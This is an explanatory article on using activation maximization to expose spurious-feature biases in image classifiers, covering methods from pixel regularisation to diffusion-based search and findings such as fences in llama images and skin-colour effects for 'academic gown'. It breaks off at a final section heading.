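# Activation maximization as a test for hidden biases in classifiers, and whether removing those biases improves generalisation

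## What is activation maximization, and what would count as a hidden bias?

Activation maximization is a method for examining a trained machine-learning model by searching for an input that makes one chosen part of the model respond as strongly as possible. Researchers have applied it mainly to image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "llama" or "dumbbell". The input that scores highest for "llama" ought to show a llama. If it shows a llama behind a fence, or mostly a fence, the classifier may be relying on fences, perhaps because many of the llama photographs in its training data contained one.

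This makes the method appealing to anyone who has to vouch for a classifier, since ordinary testing can miss this kind of fault. Whether the method finds such faults reliably is a separate question from whether repairing them makes a classifier work better on new photographs. Researchers have claimed this improvement more often than they have tested for it.

### Classifiers, layers and logits

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers that record the strength of each colour at each point. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are made of stacked layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by a set of weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting number is the unit's activation. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, gives 10 to 30 layers as typical. It describes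 a rough progression from edges and corners in the first layers, through parts such as a door or a leaf, to whole buildings or trees in the last few.

Engineers train the network on labelled photographs, repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly to bring its outputs closer to the labels. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of this research, supplied 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes for its 2013 competition. The labels are the only guidance, and nothing in a photograph labelled "waterbird" marks the bird as relevant and the pond as scenery.

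The last layer produces one raw score per class, called the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on activation maximization, treats logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given that evidence.

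### The search

Write h_c(x) for the logit that a model h gives to class c when the input is x. Activation maximization looks for

x* = arg max h_c(x)

which means the input x at which h_c(x) is largest. The procedure is training turned around. In training the images stay fixed and the weights change; here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. A computer can calculate how the logit would respond to a small change in each pixel, so it can start from random noise or a blank image, nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the logit, and repeat until the score stops rising.

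The name comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They maximised the activation of hidden units, the units between input and output, rather than class scores, in networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural photographs. They held the input to a fixed length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), because otherwise the search can often raise the activation just by intensifying the whole picture. The search can also get stuck on a local peak, so they ran it from nine random starting points. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

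Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the class scores of an ImageNet classifier, as far as they knew for the first time. They started from a blank image and subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of the input's length, instead of fixing that length. They maximised the logit rather than the probability because a search can raise the probability of "dumbbell" by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes, without adding any evidence for a dumbbell to the image. This difference matters when the aim is to find biases. When they tried maximising probabilities, the images were less clear.

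### A classifier with two features

A toy case shows why such an input might expose a bias. Suppose that two numbers describe every image, the strength of the object and the strength of the background, and that the classifier computes

logit = 2 × object + 1 × background

The logit can grow without limit unless the input is constrained, so we fix the input vector's length at 1. The object alone, (1, 0), scores 2, and the background alone, (0, 1), scores 1. Equal amounts of each, about (0.71, 0.71), score 2.12. The maximum score is 2.24, at about (0.89, 0.45), which is the weight vector (2, 1) divided by its length, √5. The best input therefore contains half as much background as object, the same proportion as in the weights. Erhan and colleagues noted the general rule that when a unit's response is linear in its input, the best input is proportional to the weights. The penalty that Simonyan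 and colleagues used gives the same mixture. If λ is the size of the penalty, the solution is 1/λ of object and 1/(2λ) of background, so λ changes the picture's intensity but not its composition.

The relation is looser in a real network, where the logit is a highly non-linear function of the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues treated it as linear only near a given image. A best input may therefore show only one of several things that raise the logit. Without further constraints it may also look like noise, which is why a lot of later work went into making the images readable.

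A best input can be synthesised by optimisation, as above, or selected from a collection of real photographs by keeping those the classifier scores highest. The two methods can give different results. Suppose the toy classifier were logit = 2 × object, so that the background has no weight, and every available photograph of the object also showed the background. The selected best input would contain the background, and a viewer may well suspect a bias that does not exist. The synthesised input would be (1, 0), which is the object alone. *Feature Visualization* gives this as the main argument for optimisation, which separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. The same article grants that real photographs show a wider range, including moderate responses, whereas optimisation usually yields a single extreme example.

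It is less certain how much this advantage helps a human viewer. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* asked people which of two square patches, laid over an image, would change a unit's activation more. People who had seen images synthesised to activate the unit strongly chose correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people who had seen selected photographs did about as well. The task tested single units and small patches, not class-level biases, but the result is a reason not to assume that people can pick up the causal information in a synthesised image by looking at it.

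### Core and spurious features

A background that appears in a best input is a fault only if the classifier should not rely on it. A core feature belongs to the class itself, like the body of a bird. A spurious feature is one that the classifier uses for a class even though it only happens to occur with that class in the training data. The standard example, used throughout the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), is sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds when most waterbirds appear in front of water. *DDB* (2025), a paper on rebalancing training data, uses the task of telling blond from non-blond people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Hair colour is the core feature. Gender and hair length become spurious features because most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair.

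Each combination of class and the other attribute defines a group. The bird data has four groups, one of which is waterbirds photographed on land. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. A hidden bias is either reliance on a spurious feature or unequal performance across groups, when ordinary test accuracy does not reveal it.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing algorithms automatically, defines the spurious part of an input in terms of probability. It is the part that adds information about the label beyond what the core part carries during training, but adds none during deployment. The survey on shortcuts instead makes the definition depend on the task, so someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat could call the water relevant and the bird spurious.

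These definitions disagree about the standard example. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, so a blurred bird on a pond is more likely to be a waterbird, both in the training photographs and in most later ones. The pond is therefore not spurious under the probabilistic definition, but it is under the task-based one. This matters for repair because a classifier that stops using a correlation that holds beyond the training photographs may lose accuracy on new ones.

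### Bias in the data and bias in the model

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reserves "spurious correlation" for a property of the data and "shortcut" for a model's reliance on that property. Some correlations exist in the world, like water behind waterbirds, while others come from how people gathered the photographs. For example, if every waterbird picture in a collection has a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, the signature predicts the label only in that collection.

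Biased data need not produce a biased model, since a network trained on such photographs could in principle use only the bird. In practice, networks often rely on the background too, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why. Once a network can use the background to classify most of the training photographs correctly and confidently, the error on those photographs flattens out. Little pressure then remains to adjust the weights towards the bird, and the network fits the few exceptions one by one. The paper proposes using a classifier that models what images of each class look like, instead of only learning to tell the classes apart. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) examined models that exaggerate the imbalances in their training data. The amount of exaggeration varied with the model's capacity, accuracy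 and overconfidence, and with the amount of training data. It occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class.

Models can also amplify bias when their training sets have no existing imbalance, as *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) showed in experiments. But equal label counts don't guarantee that a dataset is unbiased. *DPA* (2024) used 288 photographs for each combination of male or female with sink or no sink, then added a one-pixel cue that no label recorded. A model trained on these photographs was more likely to predict "male" for pictures with a sink and "female" for pictures without.

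Activation maximization examines only the model. If the input that maximizes the "llama" logit contains a fence, that is evidence that fences raise the logit. Concluding that the training set contains too many fences requires examining the training set.

### Why test accuracy misses it, and what "generalises better" can mean

Developers usually set aside part of a dataset before training and report accuracy on that part. The held-out photographs come from the same collection, so they have the same backgrounds, such as ponds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons, in which the moons are smaller and each shape's position correlates with its category. A classifier can succeed by using shape, the number of white pixels or position, and testing it on more pictures of the same kind can't distinguish these rules. Counting pixels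 would fail on a test set with randomised sizes. The plain network in the demonstration had learned position.

Suppose that, in the bird example, 950 of 1,000 held-out photographs show the bird against its usual background. A classifier that uses only the background scores 95% overall, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets the other 50 wrong. A classifier that uses only the bird, and is right 90% of the time in every group, scores 90% overall, so it looks worse when judged by overall accuracy alone.

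Whether one classifier generalises better than another therefore depends on the test. On held-out data of the same kind as the training data, the bird classifier scores five points lower than the background classifier.

The same intervention produces a large gain on a bias-specific test, which is a test set built around one known bias. Waterbirds and CelebA serve as such tests when researchers report worst-group accuracy. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) suppressed the internal features that their method ranked as most suspect, without retraining the model. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. But on CelebA the suspect features only partly matched the annotated gender attribute. A bias-specific test measures reliance on the labelled attribute, which may differ slightly from what the model learned.

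An external test uses data from a source that played no part in building, diagnosing or repairing the classifier. This test matters most to most people who want to use a classifier, and the need for it is clearest in medicine. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) cites a classifier for pneumonia in chest X-rays that worked only on images from certain hospitals, and the survey on shortcuts lists hospital identifiers among the irrelevant cues that medical models have used. Removing the identifiers should help on a test built around them, but a new hospital may also have different machines and patients, so the benefit there could be large, small or absent.

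### The claim in two parts

The best-known early example of a bias in a best input comes from the Google post. Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesised images for "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and added that visualization can help to correct "these kinds of training mishaps". They don't report checking the training photographs or correcting the network.

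Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, argue that inputs that maximise a classifier's output for a class reveal the biases it has learned, and that repairing those biases improves the classifier. They maximise the class logit while keeping the model's internal activations close to those that real images cause, and they call the result a prototype. Because the search needs no test set, they describe it as "data-independent" and argue that it can expose failures that no test set contains an example of. Their example is a prototype for "academic gown" with a prominent light-skinned face. In their account, a biased prototype points to biased data, which developers can correct before retraining the model.

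Researchers are still developing ways to find hidden biases. *DEXTER* (2025) uses activation maximization to look for spurious correlations, and *UNBOX* (2026) runs a related search using only a classifier's output probabilities. For "daisy", it found background vegetation rather than the shape of the flower. When Tagade and Rumbelow wrote, there was much less evidence that removing such biases improves generalisation. They checked their diagnosis by comparing the classifier's accuracy on lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people in gowns, but they only proposed retraining. Activation maximization can accurately show that a network has learned to associate dumbbells with arms, yet retraining it on dumbbells without arms might still do little for its accuracy on photographs from other sources.

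## How are best inputs made so that a person can read them?

Unconstrained activation maximization on an ordinary image classifier tends to produce something like coloured static. The classifier gives it a very high score for "llama", but a person sees nothing recognisable. Tagade and Rumbelow call such results adversarial images, because they raise the score without showing any feature of the class. A person can't identify a bias from such an image, so practical versions of the method add an image prior, which is any constraint or generative model that keeps the synthesised input looking natural. The prior also affects what appears in the image, so anyone looking for biases has to allow for that.

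### Why the plain search gives noise

Best inputs are hard to read because images have so many pixels. ResNet-18, a small standard ImageNet classifier, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose that the logit is roughly linear near some image and that every number has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving each number by 0.01 in the direction that increases the logit raises it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. A viewer would hardly notice the change, but if the other logits stay the same, it multiplies the odds of the class by more than three million. These weights are invented, but the example shows why the fastest way to raise a logit is usually to make thousands of tiny changes all over the image rather than to form a recognisable object such as a llama.

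In *DiG-IN* (2023), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein plotted this gradient for a real classifier. They took a photograph of a house finch and calculated how each pixel would have to change to make "gold finch" more probable. The result was very noisy and not concentrated on the bird. The bird stood out when they averaged the gradients from many randomly cropped copies of the photograph, so the gradient does carry information about the object, but it is obscured by noise. Adding a little noise sharpened the bird further, but adding too much made the gradient too coarse to use.

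The penalty on the input's length that Simonyan and colleagues used can't dig it out, at least in the linear case, where it affects only the picture's intensity. A useful prior has to distinguish natural images from unnatural ones. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, give the general form of the constrained search, which for a class logit is

x* = arg max [h_c(x) − R(x)]

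where R(x) is large when x looks unnatural. Much of the work on readable best inputs since then has been about what to use for R, or how to do without it by searching only among images that already look natural.

### Penalties and random transformations

Static is full of abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, so the simplest choice for R is a penalty on those jumps. Another method is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step of the search, which in effect raises the average score over many transformed versions of the image. Patterns that need every pixel in exactly the right place then lose their effect, while recognisable shapes mostly still work.

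*Feature Visualization* also used random transformations, but it described the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples, and had the search adjust the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel. These waves are the Fourier basis, and rescaling them keeps the fine ripples from dominating. The method became the usual baseline for later work.

Tagade and Rumbelow went back to adjusting pixels because they found that the Fourier version produced images that were not representative of the class.

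1. Fill a 224 by 224 image with random colour values.
2. Adjust it until the classifier's logits are roughly equal, so that no class has a head start. They call the quantity minimised here the probability variance loss.
3. At each step of the main search, apply a random scaling, rotation and shift, and calculate −h_c(T(x)) + L_hf(x), where T is the transformation and L_hf is the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.
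4. Change the pixels to reduce this sum, and repeat for 512 steps. The step size comes from Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts it for each pixel, with a learning rate of 0.05.

The transformations scale the image by a factor of between 0.7 and 1.3, shift it by up to half its width and height, and rotate it by up to 180 degrees, so the picture has to score well even upside down.

They used real photographs to choose those settings, which qualifies their claim that the method is independent of data. They tried 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shift on the goldfish class in ResNet-18. For each one, they compared the resulting prototype with the average of 100 real goldfish photographs from the training set, using path similarity, which measures how closely the activations caused by two inputs agree layer by layer. They kept the combination that scored highest. Once the settings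 are fixed, making a prototype for another class needs no photographs, and goldfish was not among the 11 classes on which they later evaluated the method. But someone with a different kind of classifier, such as one for X-rays, might well need real images to tune the settings again. The evidence for the exact settings is also thin, because the best five combinations scored between 0.560 and 0.564 even though their rotations ranged from 30 to 180 degrees.

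### Matching real photographs directly

If resemblance to the activations of real images is a good way to choose settings, it could also be the objective. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes this approach and drops maximisation. It is motivated by the repetition that remains in pictures made with penalties and transformations. A search for "dog" may cover the canvas with dog faces, because each extra face raises the score.

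Their method collects reference photographs (for a class, a random selection of its training images) and records the activations in each channel. A channel is one feature detector applied at every position in the image. The method then adjusts the synthesised image until its activations have the same distribution. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of activations, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. Suppose a channel produces the values 0, 1, 2 and 9 at four positions in a real photograph, and 9, 0, 9 and 0 in the synthesised image. Sorted, the synthesised values are 0, 0, 9 and 9. The differences are 0, 1, 7 and 0, so the loss is 50 ÷ 4 = 12.5, nearly all of it due to the extra 9. Repeating a feature therefore increases the loss unless real photographs repeat it too. Sorting discards position, which may partly explain the difficulty with complex spatial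 arrangements that the method's developers acknowledge.

The pictures are much easier to recognise. For ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, the classifier assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class, compared with 21.3% of pictures from the Fourier method, even though the Fourier method explicitly optimises the class score. Görgün and colleagues attribute that low figure to irrelevant features that mislead the classifier. CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, identified the right class for 66.6% of the new pictures, 6.7% of the Fourier ones and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of the new pictures also came much closer to the class name.

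A recognisable image isn't enough for finding biases, though, and this method has a weakness that plain activation maximization doesn't share. If every reference photograph of a llama contains a fence, matching their activations will tend to reproduce the fence whether or not the "llama" logit depends on it. Best inputs selected from real photographs have the same problem. Görgün and colleagues recognise it in the case of hidden units. If one unit detects an animal's face and others in the network respond to grass, matching distributions would draw the grass too. They therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributes to the unit under study, before matching. They also tried this on classes, but describe it mainly as a correction for hidden units. The method still needs reference images, so it can't replace a search that is meant to work without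 them.

### Adversarially robust models

Another approach changes the classifier instead of the search. It uses an adversarially robust model, which is trained to keep its predictions under small worst-case changes to the input. At each training step, a program looks for the small change to the photograph that most worsens the prediction, and the model then trains on the changed photograph.

The linear example shows why robust training should make gradients more readable. If no colour value may move by more than ε, the worst change lowers the logit by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With the invented weights above, the logit falls by 15, the same amount it rose before. Robust training therefore penalises spreading a decision over thousands of small weights. The weights that remain have to belong to features whose signal is large compared with ε, such as a strong outline, so a search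 that follows the gradient will draw outlines. This calculation is exact only for a linear classifier, and it offers a plausible but unproven explanation for deep networks.

To test what robust models respond to, Augustin and colleagues searched for natural-looking images that a robust image classifier assigned confidently to a class and an ordinary classifier of the same design did not. They started from a picture of a head cabbage that both models recognised and changed it until the robust model gave that class a probability of 0.82 and the ordinary one 0.00. Images found this way kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces with little texture. Searching for images that only the ordinary model classified confidently gave richer textures and altered shapes. This fits earlier findings that robust models rely more on shape.

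Using a robust model also limits the approach as a test for bias, because its best inputs are evidence about that model, and the ordinary classifier that someone intends to use may depend on different features. *DEXTER*, for instance, compared several classifiers and found the class "jeep" biased in an ordinary ResNet50 but unbiased in its robust version. Robust models are useful for studying the method, and many of the experiments on generated best inputs use one, but making a classifier robust in order to inspect it changes the classifier.

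### Letting a generator draw the picture

Instead of penalising unnatural images, a search can restrict itself to images that a generative model is able to produce. In 2016 Anh Nguyen and colleagues placed a trained image generator in front of the classifier. If G turns a short list of numbers z into an image, the search looks for

z* = arg max h_c(G(z))

and never touches the pixels directly. Static is out of reach, since G hardly ever produces it.

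Pennisi and colleagues argue that this generator can hide biases, because it produces only images like those it was trained on. For the "bee" class of an early ImageNet classifier, the 2016 method kept producing bees, while Pennisi and colleagues' method produced flowers with no bee. This suggests that flowers alone can trigger the "bee" output. The comparison uses only a handful of pictures, but the reasoning is sound, because a high score for an object that isn't in the image is direct evidence that something else is raising the score.

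Their method replaces the older generator with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages, guided by a text prompt. The one they use, Stable Diffusion, works on a compressed version of the image and decodes it at the end. Before it reaches the image model, each word of a prompt becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and a computer can adjust such a vector gradually even though it can't adjust a word gradually. The search optimises one of these vectors, called a soft prompt, to find

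t* = arg min E_z [−log p_c(G(z, t))]

where t is the soft prompt, z is the starting noise, p_c is the classifier's probability for the class, and E_z means the average over draws of the noise. They draw new noise at every step. With fixed noise, the soft prompt would adapt to one particular picture, whereas a prompt that works for any noise can generate as many examples as a viewer wants. A faster variant of the diffusion model cuts the denoising from hundreds of stages to fewer than ten, which makes it practical to calculate gradients through the whole chain. Fixed words can steer the search too, so that starting the prompt with "A texture of" shows which textures favour a class.

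Because this objective uses the probability, a picture can also do well by lowering the scores of rival classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits. A generator makes this harder to do with meaningless patterns, but a natural background could still do it, and a viewer couldn't tell whether that background supports "bee" or only lowers the scores of other insects.

The search is also unstable. Pennisi and colleagues report that it sometimes settles on an unclear image, depending on the random start. In a study, 100 computer-science students rated how well the pictures matched the highlighted parts of real photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.08, which is clearly better than the 2.40 for an earlier method that optimises pixels but still near the middle of the scale.

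Augustin and colleagues give the search more freedom. They use a version of the denoising process with no randomness after the first draw, so the finished image depends only on its inputs. These are the starting noise z_T, a text vector C_t for each denoising stage t, and an "empty prompt" vector ∅_t for each stage, which the diffusion model uses as a contrast to strengthen the influence of the text. They adjust all of them together:

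max −L(D(z_0(z_T, C_t, ∅_t)))

Here z_0 is the compressed image at the end of the process, D decodes it into pixels, and L is a loss chosen to suit the question. To visualise a hidden unit, the search uses minus the unit's activation as L. To expose a difference between two classifiers f and g, it maximises p_f − p_g for a class, as in the cabbage example. In those experiments, the search starts from the prompt "a photograph of a" plus the class name and makes 15 adjustments, each time averaging over 16 cropped and slightly noisy copies of the image to reduce noise in the gradient.

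Because the search adjusts the noise and text for one particular picture, it can alter details that a single soft prompt can't control. This freedom doesn't bring the static back, which *DiG-IN* attributes to diffusion models' ability to remove adversarial patterns from images. An ordinary classifier behind a diffusion model therefore behaves somewhat like a robust one. The method depends more on data when it visualises hidden units. It takes the training images that activate a unit most, uses a vision-language model to list the objects in them, and builds its starting prompt from that list.

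### Searching for words

A soft prompt need not correspond to any word, so a person still has to interpret the pictures. *DEXTER*, which shares several developers with the soft-prompt method above, searches for actual words. It starts with a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …" and fills the blanks using BERT, a language model trained for that task. On its own, BERT would fill them with likely words. *DEXTER* steers it towards other words by placing a vector of 768 numbers before the sentence, and the search adjusts only this vector.

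In each step, BERT scores every word in its vocabulary for each blank. The Gumbel-softmax, a randomised selection method, picks one word per blank while still letting gradients pass through. A fixed table translates the chosen words into the vocabulary of CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion uses to encode prompts. Stable Diffusion then generates the picture, and the classifier scores it. Finally, the program calculates how to change the adjustable vector to raise the probability of the class.

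The gradient has to travel back through the classifier, the image generator and the language model, and it arrives too weak to be of much use. The developers therefore added a second loss close to BERT. For each blank, the program keeps track of which word has had the best results so far, averaged over every time the search tried it so that one lucky picture doesn't decide the matter, and it rewards BERT for predicting that word. The full objective is

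L = −log p_c − Σ_i log s_i(y_i)

where s_i(y_i) is the probability that BERT gives to the best word so far, y_i, for blank i. The addition makes a large difference. The researchers took the final prompts for 30 ImageNet classes, generated 100 images from each, and counted how many the classifier assigned to the target class. With several blanks and no second loss, the average was 11.8. With it, the average was 75.4.

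A prompt containing only the class name scored 64.7 by the same measure. Nearly all of the improvement from optimising the prompt came from 15 of the 30 classes, those for which people had earlier judged all five of the most important internal features to be spurious. The average for these classes rose from 43.1 to 63.0. The average for the other 15 rose only from 86.4 to 87.9, because an optimised prompt adds little to the object's name when a classifier relies on the object itself.

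To produce a written account, the program generates 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class. GPT-4o mini, a commercial model that reads both images and text, writes a one-sentence caption for each. A second instance of the model reads the captions, reports which features the class seems to depend on, and judges whether the class is biased. The optimisation takes about ten minutes per class, and the remaining steps take about 15 seconds. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would therefore take about a week on hardware similar to the three Nvidia H100 processors used in the experiments.

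### What the image prior adds

A generator makes pictures clear by filling in the details that the classifier doesn't determine. Görgün and colleagues call this the key drawback of generative priors, because a viewer can't tell which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the generator.

The problem can be calculated exactly for the earlier toy classifier with logit = 2 × object, whose best input was the object alone. Suppose the generator has learned that the object and its usual background have a correlation of 0.8, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The search maximises the logit plus the logarithm of the image's probability under the generator, and the solution is the covariance matrix of the two features multiplied by the classifier's weights. With weights of 2 for the object and 0 for the background, the solution has an object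 value of 2 and a background value of 1.6, so the picture shows a prominent background that the classifier does not use.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. A classifier that uses only the background has weights of (0, 2), and its best input is (1.6, 2), which shows the object prominently. This picture looks much like the one for the unbiased classifier. Pennisi and colleagues criticised the 2016 generator for this second kind of error. Their own generator, Stable Diffusion, learned from a far broader collection of images, so it can draw flowers without bees, but it has still learned which things usually appear together.

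*DEXTER* includes checks that address part of this. When the search started with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", the classifier recognised the class in an average of 76.8 out of 100 images from the final prompt, against 75.4 without the misleading word. For eight classes, the researchers also generated three separate sets of 100 images from the same prompt, and the counts barely changed. So the search recovers from a misleading first word, and chance in the image generator has little effect on the score. These results don't show that the classifier uses everything visible in the pictures, because the count only records whether it recognised the class.

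A third check comes closer. A language model extracted the visual details that supposedly mattered from each report, and the researchers added them to the plain prompt. The average number of images assigned to the class rose from 64.7 to 81.1 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 7.4 to 25.2). The number rose for 20 of the 30 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. The clearest failure was "rifle", where adding people in dark clothing, jackets and sunglasses lowered the number from 85 to 68.

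The researchers conclude that the reports are strongly grounded, since the details helped or did no harm in 27 of the 30 classes. That count is generous, because the seven unchanged classes already scored 100 with the plain prompt, so even a true detail could not have raised them. Many prompts added several details, so we can't tell from a gain which of them mattered. Some of the gain may also come from the generator. For "puck", the plain prompt scored 0 and the version with ice-hockey play and players scored 79. Perhaps the classifier relies on rinks and players, or perhaps "a picture of a puck" was too vague for Stable Diffusion to draw one properly without the mention of hockey. The check does support using the reports as a source of suspicions, though some will be wrong, as with "rifle".

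Editing a real photograph separates the two influences better, because most of the picture comes from a camera. Augustin and colleagues did this with a hidden unit that earlier researchers had marked as spurious for "fiddler crab". They reconstructed a photograph of a crab inside the diffusion model and searched for a version that lowered the unit's activation, with a penalty on changes to the crab. The sand disappeared, the crab changed little, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04. In a second photograph it fell from 0.86 to 0.16. When they raised the unit's activation instead, the sand became more prominent. The earlier pixel-based method had raised the same unit's activation further, to 9.76 compared with 5.74 for the first photograph, but the result was mostly artificial patterns and the classifier's confidence was zero.

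## Which biases have been found in image classifiers this way?

The inputs that most strongly activate classifiers trained on ImageNet suggest that these classifiers rely on fences, hands, faces, bird feeders, graffiti and several hundred other features. The strength of the evidence for each feature depends mostly on how the researchers followed it up. Some only examined these inputs, while others also searched for real photographs that would fool the classifier.

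### Fences and hands

The llama behind a fence is a real example from *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025), a thesis mostly about medical images that also includes experiments on 26 easily recognised ImageNet classes. In Inception-V3, a standard ImageNet classifier, the best inputs for "llama" and "zebra" contained diamond-shaped wire mesh and wooden slats, like those of zoo enclosures. The best inputs for "nail", "hammer", "screw" and "knot" contained fingers, hands or arms, and those for "plate" contained forks, knives and glasses.

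The suspicion is reasonable, since people often photograph llamas at zoos and hammers in someone's hand. But Carloni did not test the classifier on llamas in open fields or on empty enclosures. The thesis prints a few photographs of llamas and alpacas behind fences next to the llama picture, which shows that such photographs exist but not that the classifier depends on the fence. Carloni acknowledges that these pictures can't prove what a unit has learned. The thesis also reports that six searches with the same starting noise and settings gave somewhat different pictures, so it would help to know how many searches for "llama" produced a fence.

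### The academic gown and the mortarboard

Tagade and Rumbelow then moved on to real photographs. They generated prototypes from ResNet-18 for two related classes, "academic gown" and "mortarboard", the flat square cap that graduates wear. The gown prototype included a light-skinned face, and the face in the mortarboard prototype was much fainter. From this they predicted that the classifier would recognise gowns more accurately on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned people, and that it would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown when the photograph also contained a face.

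To test the first prediction, they collected from the internet 50 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 50 of darker-skinned people, all in gowns, keeping image quality, setting and size roughly equal. The classifier was right for 72.5% of the lighter-skinned people and 60% of the darker-skinned people. It gave "academic gown" an average probability of 0.62 for the first group and 0.54 for the second.

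To test the second prediction, they compared photographs of mortarboards alone with photographs of mortarboards and faces, leaving out any that showed a gown. Accuracy was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one. With a face, the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25, and the average probability of "mortarboard" fell from 0.77 to 0.67.

Tagade and Rumbelow also looked at the ImageNet training photographs and say that lighter-skinned people are over-represented, though they give no count. They did not retrain the classifier, so they did not test whether a more balanced training set would close the gap.

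The skin-colour result is weaker than it looks. The paper gives no measure of uncertainty, but we can calculate one from its percentages. With 50 photographs per group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.725 × 0.275 / 50 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.094

or 9.4 percentage points. The gap of 12.5 points is therefore about 1.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.18. If skin colour made no difference, about 18% of such experiments would still produce a gap at least this large in one direction or the other. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points in favour of darker-skinned people to 31 points in favour of lighter-skinned people. By the same kind of calculation, a study would need about 220 photographs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

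The reported accuracy of 72.5% is impossible with exactly 50 photographs, because each one is worth 2 percentage points. It could come from 29 correct out of 40, or from 37 out of 51 after rounding. If both groups had 40 photographs, the p-value would be about 0.23.

The mortarboard result is firmer. The paper doesn't state the size of these sets, but if they also had about 50 photographs each, the gap of 21.8 points would be 2.9 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.004. The prediction was also more specific, because it included the class that the classifier would wrongly choose. One weakness is that photographs of a cap alone may differ from those of a cap on someone's head in other ways, such as how large the cap is or how plain the background is.

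There is decent evidence that faces raise the probability this classifier gives to "academic gown", but it is unclear whether light-skinned faces raise it more. A more direct test would compare the probabilities it gives to "academic gown" for images of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people who are not wearing gowns.

### Splitting a class into components

Two classes chosen by hand are weak evidence of how common such biases are. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues screened all 1,000 ImageNet classes for what they call harmful spurious features, which can trigger a class by themselves when the object is absent. People also use context, so it may be harmless if a feeder makes a classifier slightly more confident about a hummingbird, but labelling an empty feeder "hummingbird" is a more serious problem.

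A single best input for the whole hummingbird class could easily miss the feeder, because only about 15% of the training photographs show a feeder and another 15% show part of one. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore split the class's logit into parts and made a picture for each part. They call the method class-wise neural PCA, after principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most.

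Their network has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. For a given class k and image x, they multiply each unit's activation by the weight that connects it to the class. The result is a list of 2,048 contributions, ψ(x), which add up to the logit apart from a constant. They calculate this list for every training image of the class, subtract the average list ψ̄, and find the directions v₁, v₂ and so on in which the remainders vary most. The part of the logit that belongs to component l is

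α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, v_l⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. All the α values together with a constant give back the exact logit.

Suppose a network has two units, with average contributions of (3, 2), and one component is v = (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with contributions of (6, 6) differs from the average by (3, 4). The projection of this difference on v is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the entries of v add up to 1.4, so α = 5 × 1.4 = 7. This is the full amount by which the photograph's logit exceeds the average. If the photographs with the highest α all show feeders, the feeders may be raising the logit.

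To picture a component, the researchers start from a uniformly grey image and search for the change that raises α_l the most, which is activation maximization applied to one part of a class score. They limit the total change to a length of 30, typically about 0.08 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. This limit stops the search from pushing a component to unnatural extremes, and the grey start contains no object that could influence the result. They use an adversarially robust ResNet50 to avoid noise.

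### Thirteen hours of labelling

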